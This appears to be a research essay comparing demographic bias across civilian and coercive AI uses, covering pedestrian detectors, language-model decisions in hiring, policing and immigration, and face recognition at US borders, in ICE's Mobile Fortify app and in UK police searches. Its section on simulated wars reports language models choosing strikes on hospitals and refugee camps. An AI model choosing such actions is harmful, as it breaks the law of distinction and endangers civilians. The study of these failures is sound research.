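More recent street tests have examined posture rather than demographic groups. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on almost 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people who stood with their legs together, kept their arms straight or were side-on to the camera. Hiding someone's lower body hurt detection more than hiding the head. People in these postures aren't a group in discrimination law, and an audit by race, sex and age wouldn't report results for them. Such misses could matter a great deal when a system counts civilians near a target, if a wall hides the civilians' lower bodies.

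Drones view people from a steeper angle and usually from farther away. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 150 papers from the past decade on detecting and identifying people from the air, and treats this as a problem with its own challenges. Published comparisons by sex, age or skin colour are much easier to find for street cameras than for aerial or thermal ones.

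Some of the likely causes can still guide a forecast. If detectors miss children because children fill few pixels, they should also miss children more often than adults in drone footage, unless the drone flies so high that they miss nearly everyone or its lens is powerful enough to show everyone in detail. Thermal cameras record heat instead of reflected light, so there is less reason to expect a gap by skin colour. No direct test supports either forecast.

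### Did the same group fare worse?

The table compares results across tasks and leaves out differences that were not statistically significant. A dash means the test or review did not provide a comparison.

| Task | Women against men | Darker against lighter skin | Children against adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a face as male or female (Gender Shades) | Worse | Worse | – |
| Finding faces (studies cited in *WIDER-FAIR*) | Studies disagree | Worse | – |
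| Noticing pedestrians by day (Li and colleagues) | No gap | No gap | Worse |
| Noticing pedestrians at night (Li and colleagues) | Worse | No gap | Worse |
| Drawing a tight box around a person (Wilson and colleagues; Gustafson and colleagues) | Worse | Worse | – |

Gender Shades would have been a poor basis for predicting how pedestrian detectors fail. A forecaster who relied on it would have expected detectors to miss women more often than men, which was true at night but not by day. The same forecast for people with dark skin would have been right mainly when a detection counted only if the detector's box closely matched the pedestrian's position. The forecaster would have had no reason to mention children, who had by far the largest gap. Predictions about the size of the gaps would have been even less accurate. In Gender Shades, one face-analysis product failed on about a third of dark-skinned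 women, while the gaps by sex and skin colour in the share of pedestrians detected were mostly a few percentage points.

No group in the table did better than its comparison group, so the gaps don't constantly reverse between tasks. The pattern would be less consistent if the table included the individual detectors that missed light-skinned people more often, or the intensive-care patients who moved from one end of the ranking to the other. A gap in one task therefore seems to be a good reason to test the same group in the next, but weak evidence of what the result will be.

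The forecast about children held up best, across two generations of detectors, several cities, and both day and night. It also has a simple physical explanation that researchers could check by moving a simulated child closer to the car. The cause of a gap appears to be more useful than its size for predicting the next gap.

These experiments compare civilian tasks with one another. None used a weapon's sensors or tested whether a model could tell real fighters from civilians in a war zone. The people in the street scenes also had no reason to hide from the camera, whereas fighters do, and civilians may when they hear a drone.

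## Experiments on language models across kinds of decision

Researchers can test the same general-purpose language model for bias in several kinds of decision, which they can't do with a single-purpose system such as a pedestrian detector. An employer can ask a language model whom to interview, a police force can ask it how urgent a call is, and armed forces are buying such models to help plan operations. If the same model is biased in one task and not in another, the difference must come from the task or from the way researchers posed it.

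Most of these experiments work like Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study, except that a model decides both versions of each case. The versions differ only in a name or a mention of someone's group, and the flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decision changes. Models sometimes answer an identical question differently the second time, so researchers also have to measure how many decisions flip by chance. The flip rate also doesn't measure which group the changes favor. If 4 decisions in 100 change, all 4 may have gone against one group, or 2 may have gone against each group, leaving them equal on average.

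### Ten kinds of decision

The broadest test is *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026). In February 2026, the researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, invented cases from ten areas such as hiring, lending, healthcare and criminal sentencing. In one pair of cases, they changed the name James Smith to Jamal Washington. Changes like this flipped 2.2% of decisions on average and no more than 4.7% in any area. Changing only punctuation or a single synonym flipped about 5%, so they concluded that demographic effects were within the noise in every area.

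This evidence is weaker than it seems. Each model decided only about ten pairs per area, or roughly 110 per area across all models. The rates of 3.7% for criminal justice and 2.7% for hiring represent four and three flips, which are too few to rank the areas. The 5% noise rate is also odd, because changing a name should flip at least as many decisions as chance alone does. Noise at that rate would have flipped about 55 of the 1,100 decisions, but changing names flipped only about 24. The true noise rate in these cases is probably lower than 5%, so a small effect of names could have gone unnoticed.

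Basu and Chakraborty also built 200 pairs from the real charges, ages and criminal records in ProPublica's COMPAS data. GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 7.5% of them, about twice the combined rate for the 11 models in the invented criminal cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 12%, so even this result could be noise if the 5% figure is right.

Prestige affected decisions more than names did. Attributing the same claim to a less impressive source flipped 5.8% of decisions overall and 22.6% in finance. To reduce this, the researchers used the models only to extract the facts of each case and let a fixed rule make the decision. Flips caused by prestige fell from 10.9% to zero in hiring but rose from 0.9% to 12.2% in education. The second test covered nine of the 11 models and more cases, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable, but a developer who had tested the fix only in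 hiring would have missed the increase in education.

### Hiring, lending and triage

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable models and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Each invented job applicant, borrower or patient appeared under six names that signalled a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman.

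An earlier draft reported substantial disparity because of a statistical mistake. The researchers had compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six scores with the difference between two runs of the same input. Six random draws spread out more than two do. For bell-shaped noise, the expected spread is 2.53 standard deviations with six draws and 1.13 with two, so the ratio is about 2.25 even if names have no effect. The draft had found a ratio of about 2.4. Other studies will make the same error if they compare the spread across several groups with the difference between two runs.

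With the mistake corrected, names had a statistically significant effect in 4 of 34 combinations of model, task and instructions. All four were in hiring, and profiles with white male names scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one, Sonnet advanced 50% of the profiles when they had white male names and 65% when they had Black female names. This fits Bone and colleagues' finding that finished models tended to favour Black and female applicants.

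Only Llama's results suggest that the bias exists in hiring but not in lending or medicine. Llama showed an effect in hiring but none in lending or triage, where the researchers had half as many profiles. The other three of the four results showing bias come from Sonnet and Fable, for which the study reports only hiring. Haiku did all three tasks and showed no significant effect in any.

### Police calls

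*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of a coercive use. The researchers asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, to rate the urgency of emergency calls on a scale based on one that American dispatchers use. Calls at level 1 need no police response, and calls at level 5 need specialists immediately. The researchers wrote 15 calls in English and Mandarin. In some they added Islamic dress, a Muslim name or the words "Black man", and in others they changed a man to a woman. With repetitions, this produced 19,800 classifications.

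Six of the calls described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking. The cue moved the models' ratings of these calls by an average of 0.015 levels, in either direction. For the other nine calls, which described situations such as loitering or an abandoned bag, the average was 0.207. All 34 cases in which a model's rating moved by half a level or more came from those nine calls.

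The same cue could raise or lower the rating. The table gives the average shift across all 11 models.

| Call | Change to the transcript | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a backpack in a subway station | Muslim cue added | +0.39 | +0.23 |
| Man with a backpack stands near a monument | Muslim cue added | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Drunk man harasses people outside a bar | "Black man" added | +0.12 | +0.06 (not significant) |
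| Man follows the caller home at night | "Black man" added | −0.22 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Stranger follows the caller home at night | Victim is a woman, not a man | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Some effects differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. The Muslim cue lowered Claude's rating of the monument call by 1.7 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin, but barely changed most models' ratings. The average effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the average effect of race was about half as large.

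Even when the direction of a bias is clear, it may be unclear who it harms. A lower rating may spare a Black man an encounter with armed police, but it leaves the caller waiting, which is dangerous if the man is a threat.

The 19,800 classifications provide less evidence than that many independent ones would. The researchers ran each transcript 30 times with only ten different greetings and sign-offs, and they used a setting that removes most of the randomness in a model's answers. The fifteen calls they tested are also a small sample of what people report to the police.

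### Choosing between immigrants

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, repeated an experiment in which people played US immigration officials and chose which of two applicants to admit. They gave 10,000 random pairs of applicants to 2023 and 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then used a statistical model to separate the effect of each trait. Its coefficients can be used to calculate how often an applicant would be chosen over another who differed in only one trait.

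| Applicant and rival | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man against woman | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Iraqi against Indian | 35% | 48% | 59% |
| Sudanese against Indian | 42% | 48% | 58% |
| German against Indian | 55% | 61% | 57% |

(GPT-3.5's results for Iraqis and Sudanese do not differ significantly from 50%.)

People were biased against Iraqis and Sudanese, but GPT-4 favoured both over Indians. Human bias did predict the direction of GPT-4's bias on sex, where the model exaggerated the human preference for women. When the researchers asked about nationality in interviews, however, the GPT models suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks. Testing what a model writes about a group can therefore give the opposite result from testing what it chooses.

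Men did worse than women here, and in some police calls male victims got less urgent ratings than female victims. Together with the hiring results, this is the best sign in these experiments that a bias against one group can carry over between civilian and coercive decisions. But it is only a tendency in selected tests, since several police calls showed no effect of gender.

### Simulated wars

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, it chose up to three actions per country from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the options were strikes on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. The law of war forbids these under the rule of distinction, which allows attacks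 only on combatants and military objectives.

LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90. LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one in about two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. Civilian strikes were a small share of each model's actions, since a simulation allowed up to 252, but even one strike on a refugee camp would be a grave violation.

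Drinkall tested for regional bias by setting the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East and changing nothing else. Region had no significant effect on civilian strikes, but with only ten simulations per model in each region, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Some regional differences did appear in strikes on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power plants, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Gemini-2.5 chose 82% more of these targets in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56% more in Eastern Europe. LLaMA-3.1 chose 48% more in Eastern Europe. These differences may reflect geography rather than prejudice, since a conflict at sea has fewer bridges and railway stations worth attacking.

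The simulations also do not test the form of bias that would matter most for targeting, which is whether a person's ethnicity, sex or religion affects a model's judgement of whether they are a fighter. The list of actions labelled every target, so no model had to make that judgement, and Drinkall did not vary any of those traits.

### Does a model's rank carry over?

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on a range of tasks and concluded that bias "does not transfer predictably". The fairest model in hiring may therefore not be the fairest in police work. The table shows scores for three of the tasks, where 1 is the fairest possible score. The legal task was to classify cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

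| Model | Recruitment | Medical questions | Human rights cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| o4-mini | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Llama, 8B | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Llama, 3B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Llama, 1B | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.75 |

The models' fairness ranking in recruitment closely matches their ranking in medicine, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but is nearly reversed in law, where the correlation is −0.92. Part of the reason is that the Llama models did poorly on the legal task, scoring 12 to 25 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy, against 46 to 60 for the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A model that does badly for nearly everyone has little room to treat groups differently. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the order also reverses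 among the five larger models. The tasks also used different measures of fairness, which could affect the ranking.

Three models appear in both the ten-area test and the police test. When Basu and Chakraborty changed demographic details in the ten-area test, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each changed 2% of their decisions, and Gemini 3 Flash changed 1%. On police calls, DeepSeek's average shift was more than twice GPT-5.2's and the largest of all 11 models. A police force would not have learned this from the ten-area test.

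The models rank differently for different cues even within the police test, which a single bias score for each model would have hidden. Muslim cues had a stronger effect on Claude than on any other model in the detailed results, but "Black man" had less than half the effect on Claude that it had on DeepSeek.

### Ambiguity or the kind of decision?

Guey and colleagues argue that bias appears where the facts of a call don't settle the answer. We would expect this because a name could change a borderline decision much more easily than a clear one. In Morla and colleagues' hiring test, Haiku advanced 99.3% of the clearly strong candidates, 0.2% of the clearly weak ones and 50.7% of those in between, so the candidates in between were the ones whose names had the most room to affect the outcome.

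A lack of ambiguity might also explain why names seemed to matter so little in the criminal cases that Basu and Chakraborty invented. In their published example, a first-time offender with a steady job has two grams of marijuana, and a lenient sentence is the obvious answer. The flip rate was higher in the cases based on real criminal records, which may have been harder to decide. This comparison is only suggestive, because one model was tested on the real records and 11 were tested on the invented cases.

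*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) found a similar pattern with pictures. The researchers showed eight models photographs of faces and asked questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Some questions supplied the relevant facts. For others, such as whether the person was a threat, the only sound answer was "Cannot tell". The models gave sound answers 82% of the time in hiring, 60% in law and 57% in healthcare. The researchers point out that more of the hiring questions came with the facts. Part of the difference between areas may therefore come from the kinds of question asked.

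Unanswerable questions don't always produce a gap between groups, though. Llama-3.2-Vision made an unsupported judgment on 99% of such questions, and its rates for different groups were within 0.7 percentage points of each other. A border system that treated nearly every face as grounds for suspicion could also pass a demographic parity test. Khazaie and colleagues also found that when a model seldom gave a damaging label, a small gap in percentage points could mean that one group got it several times as often as another.

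The police test can't separate the effect of ambiguity from that of severity, because all six of its clear calls were also severe. In one of the other nine calls, a woman was asking shop customers for directions. This seems clearly harmless, yet the Muslim cue still changed some ratings. The absence of violence may have predicted the bias better than uncertainty about the right answer did. Adding more plainly trivial calls would help settle this.

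On present evidence, the ambiguity of a case predicts where bias will appear better than the kind of decision does, but it doesn't predict the direction of the bias. The two Muslim cues in the table above were both in unclear calls and had opposite effects. This is still worrying for coercive uses, because software that judges whether a distant man with a rifle is a fighter will face many unclear cases. A civilian test of mostly easy cases would underestimate the bias in such software.

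The model's task also matters. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found that background, gender and age affected models' decisions but had very little effect on their summaries. If this holds elsewhere, a model may be less biased when it condenses reports for an analyst than when it ranks suspects, although the analyst could still add bias of their own.

### Are invented cases realistic enough?

One objection to these experiments is that real files contain more detail than a paragraph about an imaginary person. That detail could outweigh the effect of a name or give more clues to someone's group. Morla and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias worked in simplified hiring tests but stopped working once the cases included realistic detail. So simple tests can make a model look safer than it is.

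Researchers can also misrepresent the decision they mean to study. Morla and colleagues asked models whether to escalate a patient's case, but a clinician who reviewed the cases objected that triage prioritizes patients rather than turning them away. In Drinkall's simulations, half of the 30 options were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. Testing only one decision can also hide changes over time. The estimated civilian deaths per strike on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

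Names are also an imperfect signal of race. Morla and colleagues checked their names with two models, which classified the Hispanic names as foreign-born in 70% and 100% of ratings, compared with at most 10% for the white and Black names. In a hiring study, this confounds race with immigration status. At a border, immigration status may be what the officer is trying to establish, so the same name could have quite a different effect.

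A finding of no bias deserves particular caution. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) examined the internal representations of small open models and found that tests of their answers underestimated the models' associations between group and expertise. An association that does no harm in lending because it doesn't affect loan decisions might still affect judgments about suspects.

These objections apply mainly to the size of a bias. If changing one phrase moves a police rating by two levels, the model is sensitive to that phrase, even if the call is artificial. The experiment doesn't show how often such calls occur or whether a dispatcher would correct the rating.

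The studies are also hard to compare because their models date from different years. The tests of hiring, lending and police calls include models from 2026, but the immigration study used models from 2023 and 2024, and the war simulations used models from 2024 and 2025. None of these studies ran the stronger test of giving one current model equally difficult cases about job applicants, travellers and possible fighters, and changing the same group cue in each.

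## The record at borders and in immigration enforcement

At many American airports a camera compares travellers' faces with their photo ID, and since 2025 immigration agents have used a phone app to identify people in the street. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs both systems, and the app relies on face matching that the department first developed for border crossings. In January 2025 DHS published tests of its airport and border systems on different groups of people. Travellers can decline the airport check, and an officer can redo it by hand in seconds, so it is more like a bank's identity check than an arrest. Comparing the two uses is therefore one way to see how well an audit in a mild setting predicts failures in a harsh one.

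### Tests at airports and borders

A September 2023 DHS directive required the department to test all its face recognition for bias. The resulting report covered eight uses by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers; Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs ports of entry; and an investigations branch. According to Biometric Update's *DHS releases 'comprehensive' report on use of face biometric systems*, DHS tested some systems directly and judged others by operating records or third-party tests. Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) describes a test of the TSA's systems in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers.

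The news site MeriTalk reported these success rates by group.

| System and task | Groups that did better | Groups that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| TSA identity check, matching a face to an ID | White volunteers, over 99% | Black volunteers, 98% |
| CBP systems, matching a face | Lighter skin, over 99% | Darker skin, 98% |
| CBP portals for pre-approved travellers, matching a face | Other ages, over 99% | Ages 18 to 30, 97% |
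| TSA PreCheck prototype, confirming that a photo contains a face | Best group, 97% | Worst group, 88% |

The gaps in matching are small and may be due to chance. DHS said it had designed this round of tests to detect only differences of 5 percentage points or more, so the tests could also have missed a true gap of 3 or 4 points. But if the skin-tone figures are right, travellers with darker skin failed to match at least twice as often as those with lighter skin.

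The clearest problem arose before matching. The PreCheck prototype used one program to confirm that a photo contained a face and another to match the face, and the first did worse on people with darker skin. If the second succeeded 99% of the time for everyone, about 96% of the best-served group and 87% of the worst-served group would get through without help. Someone who looked only at the matching rate would miss nearly all of that difference. The TSA added a step in which staff take the photo by hand, which Biometric Update says takes two or three seconds.

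All the matching figures count how often the software recognized people who were who they said they were. They don't count how often it mistook one person for another, and a sample of this size could hardly have measured that. Even if DHS had compared each of 1,600 volunteers with every other, it would have had only about 1.3 million pairs, so a mistake that happens once in a million comparisons would have turned up about once.

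### Searching for one face among many

In one-to-one matching, software compares a new photograph with a single stored one, such as the picture on a passport. In one-to-many matching, it compares the photograph with a whole database, or gallery, and returns the people who look most similar. Either way, it calculates a similarity score for each pair and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the main public tests of face recognition, notes that the system's owner sets this threshold. NIST calls a failure to connect two pictures of the same person a false negative, and a wrong connection between pictures of different people a false positive. Lowering the threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives.

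Suppose the person in the photograph is not in a gallery of N faces, and each comparison has a chance f of producing a false match. If the comparisons are independent, then

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N.

| Faces in the gallery | If f is 1 in a million | If f is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 300 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 200,000 | 18% | 86% |
| 2 million | 86% | Almost 100% |

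If the two columns are two groups of people, nobody at a passport desk would notice the tenfold difference between them, and it would hardly matter at a departure gate, where CBP can limit the gallery to the people it expects on the flight. With the same software and a gallery of 200,000 faces, the gap between the groups in the share of people who get a false match is 68 percentage points. With 2 million faces, the gap shrinks to about 14 points because nearly everyone gets a false match. The second group still gets more wrong candidates per search, 20 on average compared with two for the first.

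Real systems depart from this formula in several ways. A gallery contains relatives and several photographs of the same person, so comparisons aren't independent and false matches tend to cluster. For the same average number of false matches, a search is therefore more likely to return none than the formula implies. Owners can raise the threshold as the gallery grows, and some search software adjusts its scores to the gallery's size. If the person is in the gallery, their own picture will usually score highest, so an officer who sees only the top result usually won't see any false matches. But if a system always shows its best candidate, however low the score, every search for someone who isn't in the gallery returns the wrong person.

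The chance f also depends on who else is in the gallery, because people of the same sex, age and ancestry are easier to confuse. Suppose the chance of a false match is one in a million for any two people from the same group and one in 100 million for any two people from different groups. In a gallery of 200,000, someone whose group makes up 10% of the faces has about a 2% chance of a false match, and someone whose group makes up 80% has about a 15% chance. In a one-to-one test, the software would appear equally accurate for both groups. A gallery of people arrested at a border will contain many more faces from some countries than from others, so it can create such a gap by itself.

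### NIST's tests since 2019

In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers and found differences between demographic groups in most of them. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for African American and Asian American faces as for white ones. In one-to-many searches, according to ID Tech, African American women were falsely matched more often than other groups. NIST stressed that the results depend on the algorithm, the application and the data.

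For its 2022 report, NIST summarized each algorithm by dividing its highest group error rate by the geometric mean of the rates for all groups. For example, if four groups have false match rates of 1, 2, 4 and 32 in a million, the geometric mean is 4 and the ratio is 32/4, or 8. A ratio of 1 means all groups have the same error rate. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that almost all the ratios for misses were between 1 and 2, while those for false matches ranged from just over 6 to more than 300.

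The error that DHS measured at its checkpoints is the one with small gaps, so its good results there are no reason to expect small gaps in false matches.

A large ratio between groups' false match rates can be harmless if the rates are low enough. Suppose the typical rate is one in 100 million and the worst group's is 300 times higher, or three in a million. At a passport desk, both are negligible. But in a search of 200,000 faces, the formula gives a 0.2% chance of at least one false match for the typical group and a 45% chance for the worst.

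Whether a system looks fair also depends on which groups are compared. Corsight, which sells face recognition, announced that its false match rates for men and women were equal between Black and white test groups. But in NIST's 2022 results, its worst group had a false match rate about 21 times the geometric mean, a disparity that the announcement's comparison left out.

Critics of border technology often cite only the 2019 results. Biometric Update's *Cherry picking old stats undermines US border biometrics criticism* objects that NIST updated the study in 2022 and that its lead author had warned against using the 2019 report to generalize about the technology. That is a fair objection to quoting "10 to 100 times" as a description of today's products, but the problem persists in newer software. In 2024 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, in *Civil Rights Implications of FRT*, wrote that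 even the best algorithms were likely to produce false positives for Black people, particularly Black women, and for people of East Asian descent, women and older adults. It added that developers take part in NIST's tests voluntarily and that laboratory results may not represent the products in use. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, whose summary table for one-to-one matching dates from March 2025, still reports both false positives and false negatives by age, sex and race.

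### From the port to the street

In June 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had begun using a phone app, Mobile Fortify. The app sends an agent's photograph of someone to the Customs and Border Protection system that ordinarily checks people entering and leaving the country. If the system finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search the main biometric database of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarizes the DHS privacy analysis that describes these steps.

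404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports that the app links records from CBP, the State Department, the FBI and the states. Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a fact sheet by an advocacy group, says the Japanese company NEC supplies the face recognition and that a match can show a person's name, nationality, possible citizenship status and any deportation order. It is unclear whether every search covers all 200 million images.

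| | Airport and border checks | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|
| Pose and light | A traveller faces a fixed camera | An agent points a phone at someone on a pavement or in a car |
| Gallery | One ID photo, or people CBP has reason to expect | Databases holding about 200 million images |
| Consent | US citizens can decline | Nobody can decline |
| Storage | CBP deletes US citizens' photos within 12 hours | DHS keeps every photo for 15 years |
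| If the software misses a true match | An officer checks the traveller's documents | The agent can take fingerprints |
| If it matches the wrong person | An impostor may get through | An agent may detain someone on a stranger's record |

Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports that a poor quality score did not always predict a failed match in tests by NIST, DHS and the UN's refugee agency. Modern software can often recognize a badly lit face. Poor images may therefore cause fewer missed matches than one would expect, but these results don't show how often the software matches a badly lit face to the wrong person.

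The last two rows matter more. At a checkpoint, a missed match harms the honest traveller, and a low threshold keeps the queue moving. On the street, a false match can link the person in front of the agent to someone else's deportation order, so the same threshold could be much too low. Whether ICE uses a stricter one is not public.

Missed matches can also hurt people stopped on the street. In *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), Illinois and Chicago allege that agents handcuffed Jesus Gutierrez, a US citizen who was walking home from the gym without identification, scanned his face, and then acknowledged that he was a citizen. If the app had failed to find him, he would have had little else to show them.

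DHS's January 2025 report came out about five months before the app's launch, so it could not cover the app. The directive behind the report would have required a test for bias, and it barred officials from using a face match as the sole basis for civil enforcement. But DHS dropped the directive too. The State of Illinois says this happened on or before February 14, 2025, while the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies* says the document was still online that day and disappeared shortly afterwards. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory* reports that the department's January 2026 AI inventory contains the required information but little detail about how immigration enforcement tools perform.

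According to the State of Illinois, agents had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026. No error rate for the app appears to be public. As an illustration, if 1% of those scans had matched the wrong person, there would have been more than 1,000 wrong matches.

Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reports that ICE also plans to give a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand police and other agencies. An earlier version for local police gave officers only an instruction to contact ICE or let the person go. Officers who don't see the matched photograph cannot notice that it shows someone else.

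### Two scans, two people

On the morning of October 30, 2025, agents stopped a van in Woodburn, Oregon, and detained a woman, known in court papers as M-J-M-A-, who was on her way to work. An officer photographed her and searched for her face with Mobile Fortify. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* recounts from the judge's opinion that the first search returned a "similar person" and that the officer was not sure it was her. A second search returned a different person. 404 Media, which obtained a CBP official's testimony, reports in *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* that both names were wrong.

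ICE had told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate. But the app gave two different names for one woman, and at least one must be wrong, so its results are not definitive. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai wrote that only fingerprints could have made the officers certain.

Officers ran the van's licence plate, followed it without confirming who was driving, and stopped it. They searched for the woman's face only afterwards, so the false matches did not cause the stop. Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* (2025) records that the government had released her by November 3, four days after her arrest. Witnesses testified under oath in December. On February 27, 2026, Kasubhai issued a preliminary injunction after finding that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests without warrants in Oregon. The government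 appealed in April.

One woman's case cannot show that the app misidentifies people in her group more often than others. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between false match rates of 1% and 2%, a tester would need about 2,300 scans from each group and an independent way to confirm each person's identity. ICE has made enough scans for that, and fingerprints could confirm the identities. But the app is designed to use fingerprints when the face search finds no match, so a false match ends the search, and the error goes unrecorded unless officers take fingerprints later.

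Even a facial recognition app with equal error rates could harm one group more, because agents choose whom to scan. Suppose 1% of scans match the wrong person, and agents scan 5,000 people in one group of 100,000 and 500 in another group of the same size. They will misidentify 50 people in the first group and five in the second, though a test of the software would show no gap in error rates. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) make a similar argument in an opinion piece, *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, about an operation in Minnesota in which agents made 4,000 arrests, by the city of Minneapolis's estimate.

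### A British police database

Britain has published the kind of evidence that is missing for Mobile Fortify. British police run about 25,000 searches a month comparing pictures from security cameras, phones and social media with more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec algorithm used for these searches, and the Home Office released the results in December 2025. The searches are for criminal investigations, but the task is similar to Mobile Fortify's, and a wrong result can also lead to an arrest.

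The measure was the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a candidate. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports these results.

| Group | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

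The rate for Black people, 5.5%, was almost 140 times the rate for white people, but that ratio depends on whom the laboratory tested. The 5.5% average implies that slightly more than half of the Black test subjects were women. If 85% of the Black people in real searches were men, the average would be about 1.8%. Even with the same software, settings and database, the gap between Black and white people would differ in size between the test and police searches, but Black women would still fare far worse than Black men.

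The results also came from a lower threshold setting, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* says that documents show the bias had been known for more than a year. Police chiefs had ordered a higher threshold that significantly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later because forces complained of losing leads. According to a summary of that investigation, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced potential matches from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number with potential matches would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. The lost matches would have included real leads as well as false ones.

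This is close to a repair test. Changing one setting shrank the gap, so the software alone does not determine its size. An audit is therefore valid only for the threshold at which someone ran it. The same limit applies to an earlier NPL test of NeoFace, an NEC product that London's Metropolitan Police use to scan crowds. ID Tech reports that the test found no statistically significant difference between groups at the force's settings. NEC also supplies Mobile Fortify's face recognition, but a result for a London watch list at London's threshold is weak evidence about a search of American government databases.

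The Home Office has since said that it bought a replacement algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. If the new software closes the gap on the same photographs, their quality can't have been the main cause. But a small test can miss a gap that exists. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the original problem only a week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

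### Maps, visa ratings and ages

Immigration authorities also use software that isn't designed to recognize people. The Oregon case revealed details of Elite, an ICE app that one officer compared to Google Maps. It plots people with an "immigration nexus", which, according to Biometric Update, could mean little more than past contact with immigration authorities. That includes people who immigrated lawfully and later became citizens. Officers used the app to find areas where many of them lived, and testimony described its leads as generally "not accurate".

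The fault looks much like the one in the hospital software that predicted costs. ICE wants to find people it can deport, but Elite's map shows people who have left a trace in immigration records. The two groups overlap, but the records are a poor guide to whether naturalized citizens can be deported. This is the best evidence from immigration enforcement that a cause of unfairness in civilian AI has carried over. It is still weaker than the hospital study, because nobody has measured Elite's errors by group or rebuilt it with a better target. It is also unclear how much of the app is machine learning rather than a plain database. Elite exposes naturalized citizens and lawful immigrants to wrongful stops, and studies of hospitals or lenders don't usually examine these groups.

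Software alone doesn't explain what happened in Woodburn. The judge found that officers went there because many agricultural workers lived in the area, and an agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, a pressure that a better map would not have removed.

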